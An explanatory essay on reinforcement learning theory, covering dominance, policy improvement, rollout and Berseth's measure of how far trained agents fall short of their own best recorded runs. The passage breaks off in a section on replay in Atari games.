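# Whether a trained agent can be outperformed by a strategy built from its own behaviour, and what that shows about its goals

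## What it means for one strategy to dominate another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, a board game or a simulated robot. After each action, the environment changes and returns a number, the reward, that scores what just happened. Over many attempts, training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In most current systems, the agent is a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical weights.

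Trained agents often fall short of the best possible score. Sometimes a strategy built from an agent's own behaviour, such as replaying its best game, can beat the agent at its own task. Such a strategy is relevant to the agent's goals as well as its skill, because in reinforcement learning the reward stands in for the goal. An agent that misses reward within its reach may be pursuing something else, may have had too little computation to find the better strategy, or may have no goal and just repeat habits that training happened to favour. To tell these cases apart, we need to know in what sense the other strategy is better and what resources were available to it.

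### Policies, returns and values

In a sequential task, each action affects the situations in which later actions take place, so a move that looks bad now may lead to more reward later. OpenAI's *Part 1*, which opens the company's introduction to reinforcement learning, defines the usual terms for such tasks. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of the agent taking each action in each situation. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same situation, and stochastic if it leaves some of the choice to chance. An episode is one complete run, such as a single game, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it.

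Researchers often discount later rewards by multiplying each reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay before adding them up. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies two steps away counts for 8.1. Discounting expresses a preference for early reward, and it keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends. Setting γ to 1 gives the undiscounted total, which makes sense when episodes are sure to finish.

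The return of a single episode depends partly on luck. The value of a situation is the return to expect on average if the agent follows a given policy from there on:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here s is the situation, r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ is the reward for the one after it, and E is the average over randomness in both the environment and the policy. A value depends on both the situation and the policy, so the same chess position has a higher value under a master's policy than under a beginner's.

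The advantage of an action in state s is the expected return from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards, minus V(s). If it is positive, taking the action in s would increase the expected return, even if the rest of the policy stayed the same. The definition covers one departure from the policy at a time and assumes that the policy is unchanged afterwards.

### Four claims that sound alike

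When a rival strategy is called "better" than a trained agent, this usually means that it outperforms the agent, or has a higher average return. A rival can outperform the agent and still do worse in some situations. Suppose a task has only two situations, A and B, which come up equally often, and each episode consists of a single action. The agent earns 10 in A and 0 in B, while the rival earns 4 in A and 8 in B. The rival outperforms the agent by 6 to 5 on average, but the agent is the better choice for anyone who knows that A is coming.

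Dominance is a stricter relation. One policy dominates another if its value is at least as high in every situation and higher in at least one. Neither policy in the example dominates the other. A policy that acted as the agent does in A and as the rival does in B would dominate both.

Dominance also covers situations that the agent never reaches. A backgammon program may play badly from positions that never arise between competent players. A rival that plays better from those positions and identically everywhere else dominates it but earns the same average score, so dominance does not guarantee a higher average. In a standard finite task, where the present situation contains everything that bears on the future, at least one policy has the highest achievable value in every situation. That policy dominates any policy that falls short somewhere. The next section proves the improvement theorem,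 which uses the weaker policy's own values to find a policy that dominates it.

In games against other players, people also call a strategy better when it defeats the policy. A player who always throws paper beats one who always throws rock, but this is weak evidence that always throwing paper is a good strategy, since it loses every round to scissors. The other player is part of the environment, so a policy has a definite return only against a specified opponent. A defeat shows that the policy has a weakness. Exploitability measures the size of that weakness as the amount the policy loses to its best-prepared opponent, compared with perfect play. Throwing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability has an exploitability of zero.

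A critic may also claim, without pointing to a rival strategy, that no reward function would single out this policy as the best one, and that it therefore cannot be the perfect pursuit of any goal. Whether that is true depends on which reward functions we allow. The usual choice is a Markov reward, a single number that depends on the current situation, the action and the situation that follows, but not on anything earlier. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) works out exactly which policies such a reward can pick out. In each situation the reward makes some actions optimal, and the best policies are all those that use only optimal actions.

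Every deterministic policy is the unique best policy for some Markov reward, such as one that gives 0 for the action the policy takes and −1 for any other. This reward explains very little, since it copies the behaviour it is supposed to account for, but its existence means that a poor score on the official reward cannot by itself show that a policy maximises nothing. The same is not true of every stochastic policy. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each throw with equal probability is the only strategy that no opponent can exploit, but no Markov reward makes it the unique best policy. It can be optimal only if all three throws are optimal, and then always throwing rock is optimal too.

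Similar trouble arises when a designer would accept any of several policies. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal. In one example, an agent has two actions in each of two situations, and the designer accepts every deterministic policy except the one that takes the second action in both. Any reward that makes the three accepted policies equally good makes the excluded one just as good. If the accepted policies only have to beat the excluded one and can differ from each other in value, a somewhat lower reward for the second action is enough. A richer class of rewards can also remove the difficulty. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, showed that rewards made up of several numbers can characterise every set of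 deterministic policies apart from degenerate cases. A claim that no reward fits a policy is therefore incomplete without a specified class of rewards and a definition of fitting.

### What goes into a rival strategy

A trained agent leaves behind, or can produce on request, several kinds of material from which to assemble a rival:

- Recorded runs. Someone keeps the episodes from training and picks out the sequence of actions that earned most. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, builds a rival in this way and calls it the experience optimal policy.
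- Value estimates. Many agents compute an estimate of V(s), or of the value of each action, alongside their choice of action. A rival can act on these estimates directly, or use them to judge positions several moves ahead.
- Repeated samples. A stochastic policy gives different outputs on different tries, as a language model does when someone puts the same question to it many times.
- Earlier versions, which engineers save at intervals during training. An old copy may be better in places, or may serve as a sparring partner.
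- Measured skills. Testers find out how well the agent performs each part of a task, and work out from this what it would achieve if it used those abilities together.

Most rivals also receive something that the agent did not have when it acted. A simulator is a copy of the environment in which one can try a move, see what follows and take it back. A reset button is more limited and only lets one return to a situation already seen and continue from there. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, study what agents can learn with such resets. They distinguish policies that can act unaided from "non-executable" ones, which must query the simulator to work out an action. They note that the Go program AlphaGo used a simulator while playing as well as during training. They also cite Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to earlier situations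 and explores from there. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that demands systematic exploration, it scored well above the best agents trained without resets. That result is evidence of how much resets help, but much weaker evidence that those agents made poor use of what they had.

More computation has a similar effect. A strategy that spends a minute on each move may well beat a network that takes a few milliseconds, even if both use the same weights.

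A reliable way to check answers can matter more than all of these. Suppose a language model solves a certain kind of problem in 20 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, ten of them will include at least one correct solution about 89 per cent of the time. Someone with a reliable checker can find that solution and score about 89 per cent, while someone who picks at random from the same ten attempts will still score 20 per cent.

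Hindsight is easier to overlook because it looks like part of the record. Suppose an episode pays 10 or nothing with equal probability. The average is 5, but the best of twenty recorded episodes will almost certainly show a 10. If the payoff varied because the policy picked at random between a good action and a bad one, repeating the good action earns 10 every time, so the agent missed a better strategy. If it varied because the environment was random, replaying the same actions earns 5 on average, and the rival was just lucky. Berseth therefore restricts exact replay to deterministic environments, where the same actions always lead to the same result.

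If a rival strategy outperforms the agent using only what the agent had when it acted, then the agent failed to use its own resources, and it makes sense to ask why. But if the rival also had a simulator, a checker or knowledge of the outcome, its success reflects both the agent and the extra help. Evaluators can correct for this by giving the agent the same help and comparing again, or by counting the help against the rival, for example by treating each simulator query as a step.

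### A route with a loop in it

Suppose an agent solves a grid puzzle in ten steps, with a reward of −0.1 for each step, 10 for reaching the end, and no discounting. The first two steps bring it to a certain square, the next four loop back to that square and leave the rest of the puzzle unchanged, and the last four lead to the end. The return is 10 − 10 × 0.1 = 9.0. Because the loop changes nothing, the other six steps form a legal route without it, and they earn 10 − 6 × 0.1 = 9.4. (With γ = 0.99 the difference grows from 0.4 to about 0.75, because the loop also delays the 10.) *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two rewards, and the network it studies, which was trained on a box-pushing puzzle, walks in loops like this one.

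The shorter route has a higher return on this puzzle from this starting point, but this is not dominance, because a list of six moves gives no instructions for any other puzzle. A general rule such as "skip every loop" would cover other puzzles, but applying it requires knowing at the first step of a loop that the path will return. An editor with the finished record already knows this, and someone with a simulator could find out by running a copy of the agent ahead.

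A Markov reward on positions in the puzzle also cannot make one lap followed by an exit the unique best course. If taking a lap before exiting were better than exiting immediately, a second lap would be better still. If it were worse, the agent should exit immediately, and if the two were equally good, one lap would not be the unique best. A reward that depended on history could favour exactly one lap, so the conclusion again depends on which class of rewards is allowed.

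The agent stood on the same square twice, with the puzzle in the same state, and left in two different directions. A deterministic policy that responded only to the puzzle would have left in the same direction both times and repeated the loop forever. Either the choice was random, or the agent has a memory that changed during the loop. If it has a memory, the four steps of walking also gave it four more rounds of computation, which it may have used to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a Sokoban agent forced to stand still at the start of an episode uses the extra steps to refine its internal plan.

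This puts the advantage calculation in doubt. When the agent first reaches the square, its remaining return is 9.2, and leaving at once by the later route would give 9.6, an apparent advantage of 0.4. But that figure assumes that after leaving early the agent would still make the same last three moves, which may have depended on computation it did during the loop. Without the loop, the agent might sometimes make a mistake it could not undo and never finish. Each such failure would lose the reward of 10, so a loop that lowers the return by 0.4 would still be worthwhile if it prevented failure in more than 4 per cent of attempts. The ten recorded steps don't show whether the agent could have chosen the rest of the route without the time it spent in the loop.

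## Proof that a suboptimal policy can be improved from its own values

In the grid puzzle, it was unclear whether the agent could have skipped its loop without spoiling its later moves. This doubt doesn't arise when the policy depends only on the present situation and the task is finite and fully observed, meaning that it has finitely many situations and actions and the agent sees everything relevant to the future. Unless such a policy is already optimal, anyone who knows its exact values can build another policy that dominates it.

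### The policy improvement theorem

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a once in situation s and then following the agent's policy. The advantage A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s). If a rival picks an action whose action value is at least V(s) in every situation, then by the policy improvement theorem the rival's own value, W(s), is also at least V(s) in every situation, and strictly higher wherever the rival's action has a positive advantage.

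This needs proof because an advantage measures a single departure from the agent's policy, while the rival may depart from it at every step. The proof adds the departures one at a time. Imagine a hybrid that follows the rival for the first n steps and the agent's policy after that. With n = 0 it is just the agent, with value V(s₀). Raising n by one replaces one of the agent's choices with one of the rival's, and by assumption this never lowers the expected return. So

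V(s₀) ≤ E[ r₀ + γV(s₁) ] ≤ E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V(s₂) ] ≤ …

where E averages over the rival's actions and their consequences. As n grows, γⁿ shrinks towards zero and the last term vanishes with it. What remains is the rival's own expected return, W(s₀).

Without discounting, the argument works only if the rival's episodes are sure to end. Suppose leaving a room gives a reward of 1 and waiting gives 0. For an agent that leaves at once, waiting one step and then leaving also gives a total of 1, so waiting has an advantage of zero. A rival that breaks the tie in favour of waiting will wait forever and get no reward.

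The simplest rival is the greedy policy, which takes an action with the highest action value in every situation. It always meets the theorem's condition, because V(s) is the average of the action values weighted by how often the agent takes each action, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) proves the theorem in this form, which also covers stochastic policies.

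Howard (1960) built this step into a complete method, policy iteration, which works out a policy's values, switches to the greedy policy, and repeats until nothing changes. The method grew out of his work on a policy for mailing catalogues for the retailer Sears, Roebuck (Howard, 2002). The best policy balanced immediate profit against the effect on later seasons, and its predicted gain of a few per cent was worth several million dollars a year. Howard found that policy by a slower method and suspected that there was a more direct one.

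One round of improvement may not raise the score. Suppose an agent at the entrance to a building can take 3 coins and leave, or walk into a back room for no reward. In the back room it can take 1 coin or 10, and either choice ends the episode. The agent takes the 3 coins at the entrance, but if someone puts it in the back room, it takes 1. At the entrance, taking the coins has an action value of 3 and walking on has an action value of only 1, because the calculation assumes that the agent would then take 1 coin. The greedy policy still takes the 3 coins at the entrance, but it would take 10 in the back room. This policy dominates the agent's, yet earns the same 3 coins in every episode that starts at the entrance. In the second round, walking on has an action value of 10, and the next greedy policy earns 10. Each round strictly improves the value of at least one state until the policy is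 optimal, and the process must end because there are finitely many deterministic policies.

The greedy action may not be the best change to make even in a single situation. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that it is the best change if the situation cannot come up again. Suppose instead that an agent can quit with no reward, collect 5 and stop, or collect 1 and face the same choice again, and that it always quits. With γ = 0.9, collecting 1 forever is worth 10. But the greedy policy takes the 5, because the agent would quit after collecting 1, which makes that option worth only 1. The greedy policy's gain in the first round is therefore only a lower bound on how much more reward the agent could get.

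### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the difference between two policies, now known as the performance difference lemma:

W(s₀) − V(s₀) = E[ A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The situations and actions come from running the rival, but each advantage is measured relative to the agent's policy. Kakade and Langford write the sum as 1/(1−γ) times an average advantage that gives earlier steps more weight.

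To prove the formula, we add up the advantages with their discount factors. The advantage at step t is, on average, the reward at that step plus γ times the value of the next situation, minus the value of the present one. In the sum, every value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and so cancels, leaving the rival's discounted rewards minus V(s₀).

In the coin example, the rival walks into the back room, a move with an advantage of 1 − 3 = −2, and then takes 10 coins, a move with an advantage of 10 − 1 = 9. The total is 7, the difference between 10 coins and 3. Berseth prints the lemma with the two policies swapped on one side of the equation, and that version would give −7 here.

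The lemma also implies that a policy is optimal if no action in any situation has a positive advantage, because the advantages of a rival's actions cannot then add up to a positive sum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses a similar step-by-step argument to show that rivals that randomise or remember earlier events cannot beat the optimal value either. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) states this result for deterministic policies, which must be optimal if they are already greedy on their own action values.

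In this setting, a policy is suboptimal exactly when the greedy policy with respect to its own exact values dominates it. So if such a greedy policy exists, we learn nothing about the agent's goals except that the agent misses some reward.

The lack of positive advantages proves that a policy is optimal only if it holds in every situation, including those the agent never reaches. At the entrance to the building, neither action has a positive advantage. Someone who checked only the agent's own episodes would find no mistake, although the agent misses 7 coins each time. Training may not correct this. If the agent occasionally tries the back room but still takes 1 coin there, it gets 2 fewer coins on each visit, and training will make such visits rarer.

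Kakade and Langford give a more extreme case, a chain of states in which two actions lead away from the goal and one leads towards it. With 50 states, an agent that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal from the far end. Until it does, every estimate based on its experience is zero, so all actions look equally good. The theorem guarantees that the exact values are enough to find a better policy, but not that anyone can find those values. An agent's network may contain poor estimates of them, or none.

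### Rollout

One way to estimate action values is to try the actions in a simulator. Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard procedure, rollout:

1. In the present situation, try each available action in the simulator.
2. After each one, let the agent's policy, which he calls the base policy, play on to the end. Repeat this many times and average the results.
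3. Take the action with the best average in the real task, and start again from the next situation.

Bertsekas minimises costs, which are rewards with the sign changed. If the averages are exact, rollout makes the same choices as the greedy policy, so the improvement theorem applies to it. Unlike the greedy policy, rollout only has to compute values for situations that come up. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes rollout as a single round of policy improvement and attributes its often large gains to a link with Newton's method, a fast procedure for solving equations.

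Rollout uses far more computation than the agent. With 4 actions, 50 steps left to play and 100 simulations per action, one decision takes about 20,000 simulated steps, while the agent runs its network once. *Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2024) notes that the guarantee requires perfect knowledge of how the task responds to each action, which a simulator learned from data does not provide.

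Even one round of improvement can be impractical when there are too many possible actions. Bertsekas gives the example of spiders chasing a fly on a grid. Each spider has up to five moves, so ten spiders can have almost ten million joint moves. He proposes optimising one spider's move at a time, while spiders that have already chosen keep their moves and the rest follow the base policy. This takes about 50 comparisons, and he proves that the resulting policy is at least as good as the base policy.

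Changing one agent's move at a time takes less computation, but the search can stop too early. Suppose two robots earn 1 if both go left, 2 if both go right, and nothing if they separate. If the base policy sends both left, changing either robot's move alone lowers the reward from 1 to 0, so the search finds no improvement. Comparing joint moves would show that sending both right is better. Bertsekas thinks such cases are unlikely in practice, since base policies are usually simple rules. Still, when a search finds no better action, that is evidence only about the changes it tried.

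### Combining policies and joining runs

A rival can also be built from several policies, such as versions of a network saved at different points in training. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) extended the improvement theorem, which they credit to Richard Bellman, to this case. In each situation, the rival compares every action's value under every policy and takes the action with the highest value. They call this generalized policy improvement and prove that, if the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as each original policy in every situation.

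Let M(s) be the highest value that any of the policies has in situation s. The action that the rule picks is worth at least M(s) if one of the policies takes over afterwards. In the next situation, the best available policy is worth at least as much as that one. So each further step under the rule keeps the expected return at M(s) or above.

If no single policy is best everywhere, the combined policy dominates all of them. In the earlier example with situations A and B, it averages 9, while neither policy alone averages more than 6. Barreto and colleagues point out that older policies add nothing if each new one is at least as good everywhere, as in exact policy iteration. Training a network doesn't guarantee this, so an old copy of the network may still be useful.

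Recorded runs allow a similar combination without a formula for any policy. Suppose two runs begin in the same situation and pass through the same midpoint, with these costs:

| Route | Cost to the midpoint | Cost from there to the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Second run | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| First half of the first run, second half of the second | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Replaying the better run would cost 10. The joined route costs 5, although the agent never completed a run for less than 10.

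*Data-driven Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control* (Li, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in deterministic tasks with nonnegative costs, a policy can be built this way whose total cost is no higher than the record's from any recorded situation. A completed run gives the exact remaining cost from every situation along it. The algorithm treats the remaining cost from any unrecorded situation as infinite, looks a fixed number of steps ahead, and chooses the path with the lowest total cost that ends in a recorded situation. The path can pass through unrecorded situations if the algorithm has a model of where each action leads. The paper also shows how to combine records from several policies.

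Li and colleagues require that the policy's next step from any recorded situation leads to another recorded situation, so the records can't break off early. A run that reaches the end of the task meets this requirement automatically, but one cut off at the midpoint does not, because its cost after that point is unknown.

Determinism is just as important. Suppose the two runs in the table differed only by luck, so that the first half costs 2 or 7 and the second half costs 3 or 10, with equal chances each time. Repeating the moves of the joined route would then cost 4.5 + 6.5 = 11 on average, the same as the average of the two original runs. The joined route only looked better because it combined the lucky half of each run. In a random environment, joining runs soundly requires averaging over many runs from the midpoint.

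### When the values are wrong

Estimates usually contain errors, and the rival acts on them at every step. Suppose that no estimated action value is wrong by more than ε (epsilon). The action that looks best may be worth ε less than its estimate, and a better action may be worth ε more than its estimate. The rival's choice can therefore have an advantage as low as −2ε. By the performance difference lemma, the total loss is at most

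2ε + γ2ε + γ²2ε + … = 2ε/(1−γ)

Barreto and colleagues prove this bound for a rival built from one or more policies. Kakade and Langford quote a slightly smaller bound, 2γε/(1−γ), for errors in the values of situations rather than actions.

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound for action values is 20, and a simple task shows that a rival can lose that much. Suppose the situation never changes and each step offers a choice between a reward of 0.2 and nothing. The agent always takes the reward, so its value is 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20. Declining once and then taking it forever is worth 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. Errors of 0.1 can put both estimates at 19.9. If the rival breaks the tie by declining, it will decline at every step and earn nothing, although each estimate was only about half a per cent off.

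This is a worst case. Many errors are too small to change which action looks best, and others affect situations the rival never visits. But getting errors down to 0.1 can take many simulated runs. If the returns of single runs have a standard deviation of 10, an average over 100 runs has a standard error of 1, and reducing that to 0.1 takes 10,000 runs for each action.

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value also tends to select an overestimate. If ten actions are equally good and their estimates contain independent errors, the highest estimate will usually be too high. This does no harm when the actions are equally good, but when they aren't, the same effect can make a poor action look better than a good one.

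Kakade and Langford propose a cautious update, in which the new policy usually keeps the old policy's choice but takes the rival's choice with a small probability α (alpha). This raises the average return if α is small enough and the rival's choices have a positive advantage on average over the situations that the old policy visits, even if some of those choices are bad. α must be small because a large change would lead to different situations, where the rival's choices may be worse. Their formula for a safe step gives an α of at most (1−γ)/4, which is 0.25 per cent when γ = 0.99.

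### Hidden information and false matches

In a card game, the same visible table can hide different hands, so what the agent sees leaves out facts that affect the future. A simulator that copies the actual hands gives the rival information that the agent lacked. For example, if a prize of 10 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, an agent that must guess earns 5 on average. A rival that tries both doors in an exact copy of the game and then opens the winning one earns 10 every time, but this is not evidence that the agent guessed badly.

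*Rollout Algorithms and Approximate Dynamic Programming for Bayesian Optimization and Sequential Estimation* (2022) describes a fairer approach, which simulates every hidden possibility and weights each result by its current probability. The method allows a different base policy for each possibility, so the calculation can still use information the player doesn't have. Suppose the player may also wait, which reduces the reward by 0.5 and reveals nothing. If one base policy opens the left door when the prize is on the left, and the other opens the right door when it is on the right, waiting appears to be worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, compared with 5 for opening a door now. The player waits, repeats the calculation, and never opens a door. If a single base policy has to guess in both cases, waiting is worth 4.5 and the player opens a door at once.

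*Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm* (2020) proves that in deterministic problems, rollout does no worse than the rule it starts from if that rule is consistent. A rule is consistent if it completes the same route when restarted partway along it. A network with memory may not be consistent if the simulator restores the puzzle but wipes the memory.

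The solution is to treat the puzzle and the network's memory together as the situation. In the grid puzzle, an experimenter could save the memory when the network first reaches the repeated square, force the move that leaves the loop early, and let the network continue. If the network needed the loop to work out the rest of the route, it will make mistakes that lower the simulated return. Repeating this over many puzzles would show whether leaving early still saves 0.4.

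Joined runs can also fail because two situations look alike but differ in ways that matter later. Suppose that the first run in the table reached the midpoint without a key, and the second took longer to get there because it picked one up on the way. The screen may look identical in both runs, but the second run's faster second half goes through a locked door. A limit on the whole run, such as fuel, can cause the same problem. If the first run used most of its fuel to reach the midpoint quickly, it may not have enough left for the second run's route. The key and the remaining fuel have to be part of the situation before two runs count as meeting. In a simulated robot, where positions and speeds vary continuously, two runs may never meet exactly, and someone has to find movements that lead from one run onto the other. The simplest way to check a joined route is to carry it out from the start.

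### Policies that the network cannot represent

The theorem guarantees that a better policy exists, but a network of a given size may be unable to compute it. Suppose a network is too small to distinguish situations A and B, so it has to use the same action in both. The first action earns 10 in A and 0 in B, and the second earns 4 in A and 8 in B. If the situations are equally common, the network does best by always using the second action, which earns 6 on average. The first action still has an advantage of 6 in A, so a greedy rival that can distinguish the situations averages 9 and dominates the network, even though training has found the best policy the network can compute.

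Under such a restriction, the best policy depends on how often each situation comes up. If A makes up more than four sevenths of the cases, the network should use the first action everywhere instead. Without the restriction, one policy is best in every situation, so the proportions don't matter. Kakade and Langford warn that, within a restricted class, the policy that does best from one mix of starting situations may do poorly from another.

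Rollout avoids the restriction because it computes each choice when the situation arises, using the network, a simulator and extra time, instead of storing the improved policy in the network. To find out whether the network could have done better on its own, an experimenter could train a network of the same size to imitate the rollout policy. If the copy outperforms the original without a simulator, the original policy was not the best that a network of that size could represent. If it does not, the network may be too small, or the training may have missed weights that would have worked.

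## Replaying an agent's best recorded runs

Replaying the agent's best run requires only a record of its training, whereas rollout requires a simulator and the greedy policy requires accurate values. If the replay reliably beats the trained agent, the agent came across a better strategy during training but did not learn it.

Berseth uses this comparison to ask why neural networks trained by reinforcement learning still do badly on hard tasks. They may never come across good behaviour, which would be a failure of exploration. Or they may come across it, but training doesn't turn it into a reliable policy. Berseth calls this a failure of exploitation and attributes it to optimisation, the process that adjusts the network's weights. Both failures leave an agent short of the best possible score, so he distinguishes them by comparing the agent with its own record.

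### Measuring the best experience

Berseth's experience optimal policy replays the agent's best run exactly. It uses only complete runs, so it misses any better route that joins parts of different runs. Exact replay also requires a deterministic environment, so for other tasks Berseth adds two less strict measures, which are the average return of the best 5 per cent of all runs since training began and the average return of the best 5 per cent of recent runs. He considers the recent measure fairer, since an agent may no longer have access to its older runs.

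The softer measures are averages of scores from past runs, not policies, despite their name. They don't require an agent to achieve those scores again.

To compare tasks with different scoring systems, Berseth divides the gap by the distance between the best experience and an untrained agent:

gap = (B − V) / (B − V₀)

Here B is the return of the best experience by one of these measures, V is the trained policy's average return, and V₀ is the average return before training. If an agent averages 10 before training and 110 after, and its best runs average 310, the gap is 200/300, or 0.67. A gap of 0 means the agent matches its best experience, and a gap of 1 means training did not raise its average return. Berseth then averages the gap over tasks.

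An agent can have a small gap without being skilled. If it plays the same bad game every time, it has no gap, because its best run is also its average run. Berseth imagines two algorithms with equal average scores, one of which generates better runs but doesn't learn from them, and he judges the other to be better. Someone who wanted to train a new agent from the recorded runs might well prefer the algorithm that generates better ones.

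### What Berseth found

Berseth tested two common algorithms, repeating each experiment with four random seeds. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. It learns from a replay buffer, which stores recent experience. PPO (proximal policy optimization) directly adjusts a stochastic policy using new runs, which it then discards.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average run scored close to the best 5 per cent of runs. Berseth also describes Walker2d and Humanoid, two other simulated robots, as easy tasks with little gap, but of the three he shows results only for HalfCheetah. On Montezuma's Revenge, the average score stayed near zero while the best runs scored far more. Berseth attributes this result to DQN in the text but to PPO in the figure caption. He found similar gaps in Atari games such as BattleZone and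 Asterix, and in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. In many cases the gap did not shrink with further training.

Berseth reports that agents' best experience is two to three times better than their learned performance. On Atari-5, a set of five games chosen to represent the full Atari benchmark, the normalised gap was about 0.68, meaning that training had covered about a third of the distance between an untrained agent and the best 5 per cent of runs. DQN had a higher average score than PPO, but PPO came closer to its own recent best. Berseth concludes that better exploration would help PPO more than DQN.

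Berseth then added an exploration bonus called random network distillation, which gives the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. He tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, Space Invaders and the survival game Craftax. The bonus raised average returns but also widened the gap, and he concludes that the agents learned less from their experience overall.

That conclusion is doubtful, because Berseth plots the raw difference in this experiment. If the bonus raised the average score from 100 to 150 and the best runs from 200 to 300, the difference would grow from 100 to 150, but the best runs would still score twice the average. The bonus also changes what the agent is trained to maximise, so an agent that gives up some game score to see a new room may be doing what its training rewarded.

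Larger networks had wider gaps too. On BattleZone and NameThisGame, Berseth replaced the usual three-layer network with ResNet-18, a much deeper one, and the gap grew. On HalfCheetah he tried six depths between 4 and 256 layers, and the gap tended to grow with depth. This fits his explanation, since very deep networks can be hard to train. A direct comparison of average scores would be stronger evidence, because a deep network can in principle compute anything a shallow one of the same width can. If it scores lower after training on equally good experience, the training caused the shortfall.

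### How much of the gap could be luck

The best 5 per cent of any varied set of scores lies above the average. Suppose a policy's returns are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, and that all the variation comes from chance events in the environment. The best 5 per cent of runs start at about 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, and they average about 2.06 standard deviations above it:

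100 + 2.06 × 50 ≈ 203

The best experience is then twice as good as the average, even though the policy may already be optimal. If an untrained agent scores zero, the normalised gap is 103/203, or about 0.51. Game scores are often skewed, with many poor runs and a few excellent ones, which makes the effect larger. In an exponential distribution, a standard example of skew, the best 5 per cent of runs average four times the mean. Chance alone could therefore produce a ratio as large as the one Berseth reports.

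Chance could also explain other features of his results. If a policy has stopped improving and its returns still vary by chance as much as before, more training will not close the gap. The best 5 per cent of recent runs will then also resemble the best 5 per cent of all runs, as they did on Atari-5. Berseth takes that similarity as a sign that the agents often experience high returns that they fail to learn from. The gap on HalfCheetah may be small partly because the robot earns reward at every step, so good and bad luck tend to even out within a run. If the standard deviation is only 5 per cent of the mean, the best 5 per cent of runs will average about 10 per cent above the mean, however well or badly the agent has learned.

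None of this shows that luck produced the gaps. Some of the variation comes from the policy's own choices, and a good run may contain choices worth repeating. The softer measures can't separate the effects of those choices from luck.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a paper on how to evaluate agents on Atari games, identifies a similar problem. Researchers often reported an agent's best score from any point in training, which is biased upwards because they picked it for being high. The paper recommends evaluating the agent from that point again, independently. Researchers could do the same here by saving the version of the network that produced the best runs and letting it play again. If its new scores are also high, later training lost a good policy. If they fall back to the average, the old scores were partly due to luck, either in the environment or in the policy's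 own random choices.

### Replay in deterministic games

Berseth acknowledges that his measures may overestimate what a policy could achieve, so he also tested DQN on fully deterministic versions of MinAtar Space Invaders and Breakout. The best recorded run is still an extreme case, chosen afterwards from many, but replaying it earns the same score every time, so the objection about luck in the environment doesn't apply. The single best run scored higher than the best 5 per cent, which scored higher than the learned policy, so in these two games the agent's record contained a strategy that outperformed it.

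Part of this difference comes from the random actions DQN takes to explore. At each step, there is a small probability that it picks an action at random instead of using its value estimates. Suppose each step has a 5 per cent chance of a random action that ruins the run. About 5 per cent of 58-step runs will avoid such an action, and these will be the best 5 per cent. They show how the agent plays without random actions, so the gap would disappear if those actions were turned off.

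Berseth made this comparison by having each agent always take the action it rated highest. In MinAtar Breakout, this greedy play came close to the best 5 per cent of runs, so most of that gap came from exploration. Greedy play also did well in Space Invaders, but it still fell far short of the best recorded run. This shortfall is his clearest evidence that the agent failed to learn from good experience during training, because neither luck in the environment nor deliberate random actions can explain it.

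Turning off randomness doesn't always help. On HalfCheetah and Montezuma's Revenge, PPO did poorly when it always took its preferred action. Berseth suggests that the agent did poorly on HalfCheetah because it soon reached situations unlike those it had trained on. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* notes that on Atari games, policies with some random actions tend to beat greedy ones.

Even in a deterministic game, replay has the advantage of selecting actions by step number, which the network may not have as an input. Suppose a player must call ten coin tosses that come out the same way in every episode. If an agent guesses at random in 5,000 episodes, there is about a 99 per cent chance that at least one run gets all ten right, and replaying that run earns full marks. But if the screen looks the same before every toss and the network has no memory, it cannot learn the sequence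 because it has no input that distinguishes one toss from another.

The finished policy also cannot look up past runs when it plays, because it has only its weights and the current situation. The failure to use the record is therefore a limitation of the training algorithm, and the agent's failure to repeat a good run is weak evidence that it is pursuing some other goal.

### The Brute and sticky actions

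Researchers had worried about replay on Atari games for years before Berseth. The original Atari test suite, the Arcade Learning Environment, always started a game in the same state, and in almost all games the same actions led to the same outcome. So an algorithm could score well by memorising a sequence of actions, without using what was on the screen.

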